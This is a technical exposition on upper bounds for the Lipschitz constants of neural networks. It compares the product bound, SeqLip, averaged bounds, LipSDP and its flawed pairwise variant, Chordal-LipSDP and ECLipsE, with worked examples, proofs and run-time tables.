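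Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares the singular values. After $t$ steps, the method takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and then the $2^t$-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so every estimate is an upper bound. The table shows both methods on the matrix with rows $(3,-4)$ and $(0,5)$, whose spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.70820$. Power iteration starts from $(1,0)$.

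| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00000 | 7.07107 |
| 1 | 6.40312 | 6.72881 |
| 2 | 6.70412 | 6.70833 |
| 3 | 6.70815 | 6.70820 |

If power iteration started from $(3,1)$ instead, it would stay at the smaller singular value, 2.236, because that vector has no component in the top direction. A random start makes this practically impossible, but convergence can still be slow if the two largest singular values are close. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes this dependence on the start and proposes Gram iteration, which is deterministic. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that Gram iteration converges quadratically.

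Rounding errors can still push a computed value below the true norm. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. After each step, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. Exact rational arithmetic takes tens of hours to compute the norm for the input layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which has 3,072 inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore uses 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounds every error bound upward.

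### The absolute value network

Even with exact norms, the product can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, the product is 2, twice the true constant. Using $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norms throughout also gives 2.

Other weights cannot improve on this. Take any network with one hidden layer, $\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_ix+b_i)$ plus a constant, that computes $|x|$. Far to the right, only the units with $a_i>0$ have a nonzero slope, so their products $c_ia_i$ must add up to 1. Far to the left, the products for the units with $a_i<0$ must add up to $-1$. Therefore

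$$\|c\|_2\,\|a\|_2\ge\sum_i|c_ia_i|\ge2.$$

According to Splittgerber, Huster and colleagues showed that no ReLU network with a layerwise bound below 2 can learn the absolute value. A training method that caps the bound below 2 therefore rules out this function. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves that if a ReLU network's weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network's function is linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backward, so for the gradient to have length 1, no layer can shorten it either. ReLU shortens it whenever it switches off a unit that the gradient reaches.

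An activation that sorts its inputs avoids the problem. The first layer computes $(x,-x)$ as before. Sorting the pair gives $(|x|,-|x|)$, and output weights $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ turn this into $|x|$. The norms are now $\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so their product is exactly 1. Training may not find such weights. In Splittgerber's experiments on the absolute value, the product bound for sorting networks was still 60% too high on average, though much closer than for ReLU networks. Capping the product is still a common way to control the constant because it is easy to compute. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) studies how well deep ReLU networks can approximate functions under such a cap.

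### Misaligned layers

A matrix $M$ stretches its top right singular vector $v$ the most, and $Mv=\|M\|_2\,u$, where $u$ is its top left singular vector. Two layers with activation slopes $\sigma$ between them have the combined Jacobian $M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1$. Its norm equals $\|M_2\|_2\|M_1\|_2$ only if $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)$ maps the top left singular vector of $M_1$ to the top right singular vector of $M_2$ without shortening it. For equality in a deeper network, this has to happen at every activation layer for the same input.

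In the absolute value network, the two vectors are $u_1=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which are at right angles. The slopes can only shrink the entries of $u_1$, so

$$v_2^\top\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,u_1=\frac{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}{2},$$

which is at most $\tfrac12$ in absolute value when the slopes lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the product bound of 2 gives 1, the true constant.

For any perceptron whose activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, letting the slopes vary freely gives the bound

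$$L(f)\le\max_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{K-1}}\big\|M_K\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{K-1})\cdots\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1)\,M_1\big\|_2.$$

For the absolute value network, this maximum and the bound from semidefinite programming are both 1. The maximum is hard to compute in general. The norm is convex in each slope, so a maximum occurs where every slope is 0 or 1, but 60 hidden units have $2^{60}\approx10^{18}$ combinations of these slopes.

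### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux make the problem smaller by splitting it into one maximization per activation layer. Their method, SeqLip, writes each matrix as $M_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$, where $U_i$ and $V_i$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma_i$ contains the singular values. It then factors each middle $\Sigma_i$ into $\Sigma_i^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{1/2}$ and gives one half to the activation layer on either side. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

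$$L(f)\le\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\max_{\sigma_i}\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1}V_{i+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i)\,U_i\tilde\Sigma_i\big\|_2,$$

with $\tilde\Sigma_i=\Sigma_i^{1/2}$ for the middle layers and $\tilde\Sigma_i=\Sigma_i$ for the first and last. The outermost orthogonal matrices don't affect the norm and drop out. Three hidden layers of 20 units now require about three million patterns in total instead of $10^{18}$. The result never exceeds the product bound, because each factor is at most $\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1}\|_2\|\tilde\Sigma_i\|_2$.

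How much can SeqLip gain? If each matrix has one dominant singular value, the gain at an activation layer is the largest possible value of $|v^\top\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,u|$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two singular vectors that meet there. To maximize it, set the slope to 1 wherever $u_iv_i$ is positive and to 0 elsewhere, or the other way round. For independent random unit vectors with $n$ entries, each $u_iv_i$ behaves like $XY/n$ with $X$ and $Y$ standard normal. The sum of the positive terms therefore tends to

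$$\mathbb E\big[\max(XY,0)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X|\;\mathbb E|Y|=\tfrac12\cdot\frac2\pi=\frac1\pi.$$

So each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about $\pi$, and the four activation layers between five linear layers reduce it by a factor of about 97. This estimate assumes wide layers, activation slopes between 0 and 1, top singular vectors that are random and independent from one matrix to the next, and a negligible second singular value in every matrix. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem guarantees only that each activation layer multiplies the bound by 0.54, rather than by $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. If it is half of the first, the theorem guarantees no reduction.

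The networks used to test the bounds were ReLU perceptrons with two inputs and 20 units per layer, trained on 15,000 points from a random smooth function. With only two inputs, a grid search over the gradient comes close to the true constant, although strictly it gives a lower bound.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
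| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about 5 times the grid-search value with four layers and more than 1,100 times with ten. SeqLip reduces the ten-layer ratio to 144, an improvement by a factor of 7.8, compared with an idealized estimate of $\pi^9\approx30{,}000$. SeqLip multiplies the bound by only 0.80 to 0.87 per activation layer, so the singular vectors of these trained networks were far from the random, dominant ones assumed in the idealized estimate.

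Checking every pattern is feasible up to about 20 units per layer. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the best slopes by gradient ascent, a variant they call Greedy SeqLip. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, which makes its result too small to be a proved bound. In the ten-layer network it found 2,463.36, while the exact SeqLip value is 2,463.44. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check it, but for larger layers nobody knows the exact value. For very wide layers, as in the image classifier AlexNet, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, which can lower the result further.

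### Averaging over linear and nonlinear parts

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the fact that ReLU is half linear:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

Substituting this into a network with one hidden layer splits the output into two parts. In the first part, nothing separates the two matrices, so it has constant $\tfrac12\|M_2M_1\|_2$. In the second, an absolute value separates them, and multiplying the constants gives $\tfrac12\|M_2\|_2\|M_1\|_2$. The bound is the sum,

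$$L(f)\le\tfrac12\big(\|M_2M_1\|_2+\|M_2\|_2\|M_1\|_2\big).$$

For the absolute value network, $M_2M_1=1-1=0$, so the bound is $(0+2)/2=1$, which is again exact. The same split works for any activation whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, such as tanh. For activations like the sine, whose slopes range from $-1$ to 1, the linear part is zero and the bound reduces to the product bound.

With more layers, one makes the same split at every activation. Three linear layers give

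$$\tfrac14\big(\|M_3M_2M_1\|+\|M_3M_2\|\|M_1\|+\|M_3\|\|M_2M_1\|+\|M_3\|\|M_2\|\|M_1\|\big),$$

and $K$ layers give an average of $2^{K-1}$ terms: 512 for ten layers and more than 500 million for thirty. Written out like this, the cost is exponential in depth. Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that produces the same number from the bounds for the shorter networks. It needs only the norms of products of consecutive matrices, of which there are $K(K+1)/2$, or 465 for thirty layers.

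The last term of the average is the product bound, so the averaged bound is at least the product bound divided by $2^{K-1}$. In practice the gain is smaller. On average across 1,000 random networks with layer sizes 8, 10, 6 and 3, the averaged bound was 67% of the product bound, and the maximum over free slopes was 45%.

That maximum can still be well above the true constant. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, use the small network

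$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$$

as an example. The first two terms always add up to $x_2-x_1$, so the gradient is either $(-1,1)$ or $(1,0)$ and the constant is $\sqrt2$. The other bounds are easy to work out by hand:

| Network | True constant | Free slopes | Averaged bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
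| Three hidden units | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.07 | 5.13 |

The value 2.83 comes from switching on the first two units and switching off the third. No input produces this pattern, because $x_2-x_1$ and $x_1-x_2$ cannot both be positive. A method that chooses each unit's slope independently cannot rule such patterns out.

Removing the activations leaves a linear network with constant $\|M_2M_1\|_2$. This is not an upper bound for the original network, because it is 0 for the absolute value network. Geuchen and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output has a constant of at least $\tfrac12\|M_2M_1\|_2$. Combettes and Pesquet show that if all the weights are nonnegative, $\|M_K\cdots M_1\|_2$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at any depth.

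### Sigmoid layers

For sigmoid networks, the easiest improvement is to use the sigmoid's true constant of 1/4 instead of 1. With a sigmoid after every layer but the last, the product bound becomes

$$L(f)\le\frac{\|M_K\|_2\cdots\|M_1\|_2}{4^{K-1}}.$$

If three hidden layers and the output layer each have spectral norm 3, the bound drops from 81 to about 1.27. SeqLip and the averaged bound shrink by the same factor of 4 per activation layer, because the activation slopes now lie between 0 and 1/4.

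The identity $\tanh x=2\sigma(2x)-1$ provides a check on the bound. Doubling the weights before and after each activation turns a tanh network into a sigmoid network and multiplies the product of norms by 4 per activation layer. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 cancels this factor, so both networks get the same bound.

The product bound can be far above the true constant even with the correct slope. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid in the absolute value network gives $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, which equals 1 for every $x$ and so has constant 0. The product bound is 2 with the incorrect slope of 1 and 0.5 with the correct slope of 1/4. Treating the two slopes as free gives a bound of 0.25 rather than 0, because it does not use the fact that the sigmoid is equally steep at $x$ and $-x$.

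### Random networks

Nobody knows the true constant of a trained network of realistic size, so it is hard to say how loose the product bound is. Networks with random weights are an exception, because the growth of their constants can be derived using probability theory. Geuchen and colleagues consider ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of width $N$. The hidden weights are normally distributed with variance $2/N$, so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average, and the output weights have variance 1. This is a variant of He initialization, a common way to set the weights before training.

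With one hidden layer, they prove that the Euclidean constant is of order $\sqrt d$ with high probability, meaning that it lies between two fixed multiples of $\sqrt d$, whatever the width. The product bound grows with the width. By standard results on random matrices, the first layer has spectral norm close to $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{d/N})$ and the output layer close to $\sqrt N$. For $d=100$ inputs, where $\sqrt d$ is 10, the product of these norms is about 156 with $N=10{,}000$ hidden units and about 1,430 with a million.

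This gap comes from the multiplication itself. The output weights form a random vector of length about $\sqrt N$ in $N$ dimensions, but near any given input the hidden layer can only move within a $d$-dimensional subspace. The part of the weight vector in that subspace has length about $\sqrt d$. The product bound uses the full length, as if the hidden layer could move straight along the weight vector.

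For deeper networks, the upper bound of Geuchen and colleagues still contained a factor of $(3\sqrt2)^L$, while their lower bound was $\tfrac14\sqrt d$ at any depth. It was therefore unclear whether the true constant grows exponentially with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, settled the question for networks without biases. If the width is at least of order $dL^6\ln(eL)$, the constant is of order

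$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}.$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8. Over the same range, the product bound grows by a factor of about 11,600, because each additional square weight matrix has spectral norm close to $2\sqrt2$. Dirksen and colleagues also show that if the layers are wide enough, the Lipschitz constant of the network without its output layer stays bounded as depth grows. So even if we computed the exact constant for all the hidden layers together, multiplying it by $\sqrt N$ for the output layer would give a bound that is too large by a factor of order $\sqrt{N/d}$, up to the logarithm.

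The same lower bound holds with any biases, but the best upper bound for common bias distributions, such as the normal, is of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N})$. For $\ell_\infty$ inputs and no biases, the constant is of order $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean one. Multiplying a Euclidean bound by $\sqrt d$ to get an $\ell_\infty$ bound therefore loses only a constant factor on these networks.

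These theorems describe a network before training, and training changes the singular vectors. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) studies gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer and a differentiable activation. It bounds the Lipschitz constant at every training step, with high probability, if the learning rate eventually decays exponentially. In the paper's small experiments, networks trained at a constant learning rate had similarly regular outputs, which the theorem does not explain.

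## A multilayer perceptron bounded by semidefinite programming

The product bound treats each layer separately, and the maximum over free slopes covers all layers together but takes exponential time to compute. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bounds the whole perceptron by solving a single convex problem. Its method, LipSDP, describes every activation by a quadratic inequality and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities.

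The convex problem is a semidefinite program, in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must have no negative eigenvalue. Standard solvers find the global minimum of such a problem in polynomial time.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

An activation function is slope-restricted if every chord of its graph has a slope between two fixed numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $v$ be the difference between two inputs to the function and $\eta$ the difference between the outputs. The chord's slope is $\eta/v$, so

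$$(\eta-\alpha v)(\beta v-\eta)\ge0.$$

For ReLU and tanh, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, and the inequality becomes $\eta(v-\eta)\ge0$, so the output moves in the same direction as the input and at most as far. Fazlyab and colleagues use the same two numbers for the sigmoid, although its slope is at most $\tfrac14$. They also require $\alpha\ge0$, which excludes GELU because its slope falls to about $-0.13$, but the inequality also holds for negative $\alpha$.

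A network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=M_2\,\rho(M_1x+b_1)+b_2$. If two inputs differ by $\delta$, the biases cancel and the inputs to the hidden units differ by $M_1\delta$. If the hidden units' outputs differ by $\eta$, the network's outputs differ by $M_2\eta$. The aim is to find a small $\gamma$ such that $\|M_2\eta\|_2^2\le\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2$ for every pair of inputs, which makes $\sqrt\gamma$ a Lipschitz bound.

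Each hidden unit satisfies $\eta_i\big((M_1\delta)_i-\eta_i\big)\ge0$. Multiply this by $2t_i$, where $t_i\ge0$ is a multiplier that the solver may choose, and add up the results for all units. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the sum is

$$2\eta^\top T(M_1\delta-\eta)\ge0.$$

Suppose that $\gamma$ and $T$ satisfy

$$\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2-\|M_2\eta\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\eta^\top T(M_1\delta-\eta)$$

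for all vectors $\delta$ and $\eta$, including pairs that the network can never produce. For the pairs that it does produce, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the left-hand side is too, and $\sqrt\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic form in $\delta$ and $\eta$, which is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I&-M_1^\top T\\-TM_1&2T-M_2^\top M_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

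The weights are fixed, so the matrix is linear in $\gamma$ and the multipliers. LipSDP minimizes $\gamma$ under this constraint.

### The absolute value network by hand

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has $M_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and $M_2=(1,1)$. Its two units are mirror images, so try the same multiplier $t$ for both:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma&-t&t\\-t&2t-1&-1\\t&-1&2t-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

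The vector $(0,1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $2t-2$, which requires $t\ge1$. On the two remaining directions, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma&-\sqrt2\,t\\-\sqrt2\,t&2t\end{bmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $2\gamma t-2t^2$, so $\gamma\ge t$. The smallest possible $\gamma$ is therefore 1, and the bound is exactly 1. Using separate multipliers for the two units could not improve this bound, since no valid bound is below the true constant.

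### What the inequalities leave out

For any slopes $\sigma_i$ between 0 and 1, $\eta=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)M_1\delta$ satisfies all the unit inequalities, even if no input produces that combination of slopes. LipSDP's bound therefore cannot be lower than the maximum over free slopes.

The identity function, written as the network $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, shows that the LipSDP bound can be loose. The function has Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP allows for both units being active at once, which would give a slope of 2, so the LipSDP bound is at least 2. The product bound, which LipSDP never exceeds, is also 2. LipSDP therefore gives no improvement on this network, although it was exact on the absolute value, whose network differs only in one sign.

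The semidefinite program for the network with three hidden units from the previous section can also be solved by hand. The multipliers $(2,2,\tfrac43)$ allow $\gamma=8$, which gives a bound of 2.83. This equals the free-slope maximum, so no other multipliers can give a smaller bound, but it is twice the true constant.

### Several layers

For a perceptron with $K$ linear layers, let $\eta_k$ be the change in the output of hidden layer $k$, and let $\eta_0=\delta$. Each hidden layer has its own diagonal matrix of multipliers $T_k$ and contributes the inequality $2\eta_k^\top T_k(M_k\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\ge0$. Adding them up as before gives the constraint

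$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I&-M_1^\top T_1&&\\-T_1M_1&2T_1&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&-M_{K-1}^\top T_{K-1}\\&&-T_{K-1}M_{K-1}&2T_{K-1}-M_K^\top M_K\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Everything outside the diagonal blocks and their immediate neighbours is zero, because each layer's inequality involves only that layer and the one before it.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one choice of multipliers satisfying this constraint gives the product bound. The minimum over all such choices is therefore never larger than the product bound.

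Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants that trade accuracy for speed:

- LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above.
- LipSDP-Layer has a single multiplier for each hidden layer. On the network with three hidden units, the best single multiplier is about 1.70, and the bound rises from 2.83 to 2.88.
- LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of hidden units. With 100 units, this means 5,050 multipliers instead of 100. It was meant to be the most accurate variant, but it is wrong.

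### The error in Lemma 1

LipSDP-Network tries to use the fact that all units apply the same activation function. At any single input, the values entering units $i$ and $j$ are two points on the same graph, so the chord between them obeys the slope restriction. Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper extends this to the differences between two inputs, and asserts that

$$(\eta_i-\eta_j)\big((v_i-v_j)-(\eta_i-\eta_j)\big)\ge0,$$

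where $v_i$ is the change in the value entering unit $i$ and $\eta_i$ the change in its output. The proof treats $\eta_i$ as a function of $v_i$ and assumes that this function is the same for every unit. However, the function also depends on where the unit starts. A ReLU that starts at 0 passes on an increase of 1 in full, while a ReLU that starts at $-1$ doesn't respond at all.

Those two starting points are a counterexample. Let the values entering two ReLU units be $x=(1,0)$ for one input and $y=(0,-1)$ for the other. Then $v=(1,1)$ and $\eta=(1,0)$. The left-hand side is $1\cdot(0-1)=-1$, or $-2$ with the factor of 2 that LipSDP uses, so the inequality fails.

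In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) reported the error. Their own counterexample uses the points $(0,1)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, for which they print a value of $-2$. The correct value is $-3$, which also refutes the lemma.

They also give a network for which the faulty variant fails completely:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

This function stays within 0.0843 of the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their version of the network, both hidden units have input weight $-1$ and the output weights are $-1$ and 1. If the only nonzero multiplier is the one that couples the two units, with value 1, then $T$ has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. It follows that $TM_1=0$ and $M_2^\top M_2=T$, and the constraint reduces to

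$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma&0\\0&T\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

which holds even for $\gamma=0$. LipSDP-Network would therefore "prove" that this function is constant.

The error invalidates every bound that relies on pair multipliers, including the 2019 results for LipSDP-Network. It also invalidates the remark that the tightest version of the program almost reaches a simple lower bound. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) couple each unit with up to $\tau$ of its neighbours in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so the error affects their results too. They found that raising $\tau$ improved the bound by at least an order of magnitude, but acknowledge in a footnote that only $\tau=0$, which has no coupling, yields a valid bound in general.

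The versions with diagonal multipliers remain valid because each of their inequalities involves only one unit. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with diagonal multipliers. Luo and colleagues still cite the original lemma for the set of allowed multipliers in their July 2026 review.

### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues measured run times on a computer with 9 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They ran the two valid variants on networks with one wide hidden layer and on deep networks with 100 units per layer:

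| Hidden layers | Units per layer | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| 1 | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 | 100 | 20.3 s | 3.4 s |
| 100 | 100 | 136 s | 40.4 s |
| 500 | 100 | 708 s | 216 s |

For networks with one hidden layer, the computation took about 140 times as long when the number of units increased sixfold. The deep networks seem to need less computation only because Fazlyab and colleagues split them into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. This let them bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50,000 hidden units in 12 minutes, but multiplying the bounds reintroduces the weakness of the product bound at every split.

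To test the accuracy of the bounds, they trained classifiers with five hidden layers to above 97% test accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip or the averaged bound. They also compared its bounds with $\|M_K\cdots M_1\|_2$, the Lipschitz constant of the network without its activations, and took the small gap as evidence that LipSDP's bounds were close to the true constants.

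This conclusion does not follow, because $\|M_K\cdots M_1\|_2$ is not a lower bound on the true constant of a ReLU network. For the identity written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $M_2M_1$ is 2 but the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound on what LipSDP can return, since the free slopes may all equal 1. Because the gap on MNIST is small, better multipliers could hardly have lowered the bounds, but the true constants may be lower still.

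The same paper tests two methods of robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes to its inputs. One method trains on images altered to cause mistakes, and the other minimizes a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss. On MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, both methods led to significantly lower LipSDP bounds than standard training. In networks with 50 hidden units, training against larger changes eventually reduced accuracy, and the Lipschitz bound fell at the same time. Among networks of the same shape trained to 97% accuracy, those with leaky ReLU had larger bounds than those with ReLU.

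Pauli and colleagues use LipSDP during training. If the multipliers are fixed and the lowest slope is 0, they can rewrite the constraint to be linear in the weights. Their algorithm alternates between reducing the loss and solving a semidefinite program that adjusts a second copy of the weights, while a penalty pulls the two copies together. One version penalizes the bound and another keeps it below a chosen value throughout training. Both must solve a semidefinite program in every iteration, and fixing the multipliers loosens the bound.

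### Why depth is expensive

In a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, LipSDP's matrix has about $nm$ rows, and LipSDP-Neuron has about $nm$ multipliers. With $r$ rows and $k$ multipliers, a general solver takes time of order $r^3 + r^2k^2$. Here that is of order $n^4m^4$, so doubling the depth can make the solver take 16 times as long.

Most entries in that matrix are zero, and Xue and colleagues use this in a version called Chordal-LipSDP. A matrix whose nonzero entries all lie within a layer or between adjacent layers has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices that each cover two adjacent layers and have no negative eigenvalue. Replacing the one large constraint with many small ones therefore leaves the optimum unchanged. For the largest network in their experiments, with 50 linear layers and 50 units per hidden layer, 49 matrices of at most 100 rows replace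 one matrix of 2,452 rows.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 50 random networks. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on networks deeper than 20 layers, but not always faster on networks of up to 10 layers, where setting up the extra constraints can take more time than it saves. The small matrices must still add up to the large one, so the solver handles them all at once and its memory use grows with depth.

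### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, avoid the large problem by working through the network from input to output. They keep a matrix $P_k$ that limits how cheaply the input can cause a change in layer $k$. A change $\eta_k$ is possible only if

$$\|\delta\|_2^2\ge\eta_k^\top P_k\,\eta_k.$$

At the input, $P_0=I$. Suppose $P_{k-1}$ is known. Subtracting the inequality of layer $k$, with diagonal multipliers $\Lambda_k$, gives

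$$\|\delta\|_2^2\ge\eta_{k-1}^\top P_{k-1}\,\eta_{k-1}-2\eta_k^\top\Lambda_k(M_k\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta_{k-1}=P_{k-1}^{-1}M_k^\top\Lambda_k\eta_k$. Substituting this value leaves $\eta_k^\top P_k\eta_k$ with

$$P_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kM_kP_{k-1}^{-1}M_k^\top\Lambda_k.$$

The multipliers have to keep $P_k$ positive definite. After the last hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of

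$$\gamma=\big\|M_KP_{K-1}^{-1}M_K^\top\big\|_2.$$

With the best multipliers for all layers, the recursion gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron, whose multipliers are $T_k=\gamma\Lambda_k$. But finding them all at once would again mean solving the large problem. ECLipsE instead chooses them one layer at a time, based on the next layer only. It picks the $\Lambda_k$ that minimizes $\|M_{k+1}P_k^{-1}M_{k+1}^\top\|_2$, which is a semidefinite program the size of a single layer. With one hidden layer, this choice is optimal and ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. In deeper networks its bound can be higher, because the best choice for the next layer may not be the best for later layers.

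ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It uses one multiplier per layer and ignores the next layer's weights:

$$\Lambda_k=\lambda_kI,\qquad\lambda_k=\frac1{s_k},\qquad s_k=\big\|M_kP_{k-1}^{-1}M_k^\top\big\|_2.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $P_k$ is $2\lambda_k-\lambda_k^2s_k$, and this choice of $\lambda_k$ makes it as large as possible.

For the absolute value network, $M_1M_1^\top$ has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so $s_1=2$ and $\lambda_1=\tfrac12$. The output weights $(1,1)$ form an eigenvector of $P_1$ with eigenvalue $2\lambda_1=1$, so $\gamma=2/1=2$. The bound is therefore $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, between the true constant of 1 and the product bound of 2. In general, $\gamma=1/\lambda_1$, and $P_1$ is positive definite as long as $\lambda_1<1$. Because ECLipsE accounts for the output weights, it moves $\lambda_1$ towards 1, which brings the bound towards 1.

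The gaps between the bounds grow with depth. In a network that takes the absolute value ten times in a row, the true constant is still 1. ECLipsE again approaches 1, ECLipsE-Fast gives $2^{10/2}=32$ and the product bound is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

The time that ECLipsE needs is of order $nm^4$, and ECLipsE-Fast needs $nm^3$. Both are linear in depth. Xu and Sivaranjani compared them with LipSDP on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 15 minutes. Each cell shows the bound, followed by the run time:

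| Layers × units | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 4.14 | 3.78 (0.02 s) | 3.77 (34 s) | 3.41 (18 s) | 3.41 (89 s) |
| 20 × 100 | 0.346 | 0.310 (0.07 s) | 0.310 (210 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.276 (789 s) |
| 50 × 20 | 49.7 | 30.9 (0.006 s) | 30.8 (24 s) | 19.0 (17 s) | 18.9 (83 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 261 | 192 (0.04 s) | 190 (216 s) | 137 (28 s) | 137 (499 s) |
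| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 (0.19 s) | over 15 min | 57.7 (189 s) | over 15 min |

In these rows, choosing the multipliers one layer at a time reduces accuracy only slightly. ECLipsE's bounds are within 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's are within 1% of LipSDP-Layer's. ECLipsE-Fast also runs up to several thousand times faster than LipSDP-Layer.

ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. It took 23 minutes on a network with 50 layers of 200 units, and with 300 units per layer it exceeded a 30-minute limit. ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 units, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

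The improvement over the product bound is modest for such deep networks. At 50 layers, ECLipsE lowers the bound by about 2% per layer when the layers have 20 units and by less than 1% when they have 100. In the very wide random networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied, each extra layer multiplies the product bound by about 2.8 and hardly changes the true constant. The networks in the table are far too narrow for that theorem to apply, but if they behave at all similarly, even the best semidefinite bounds here are many orders of magnitude too high.

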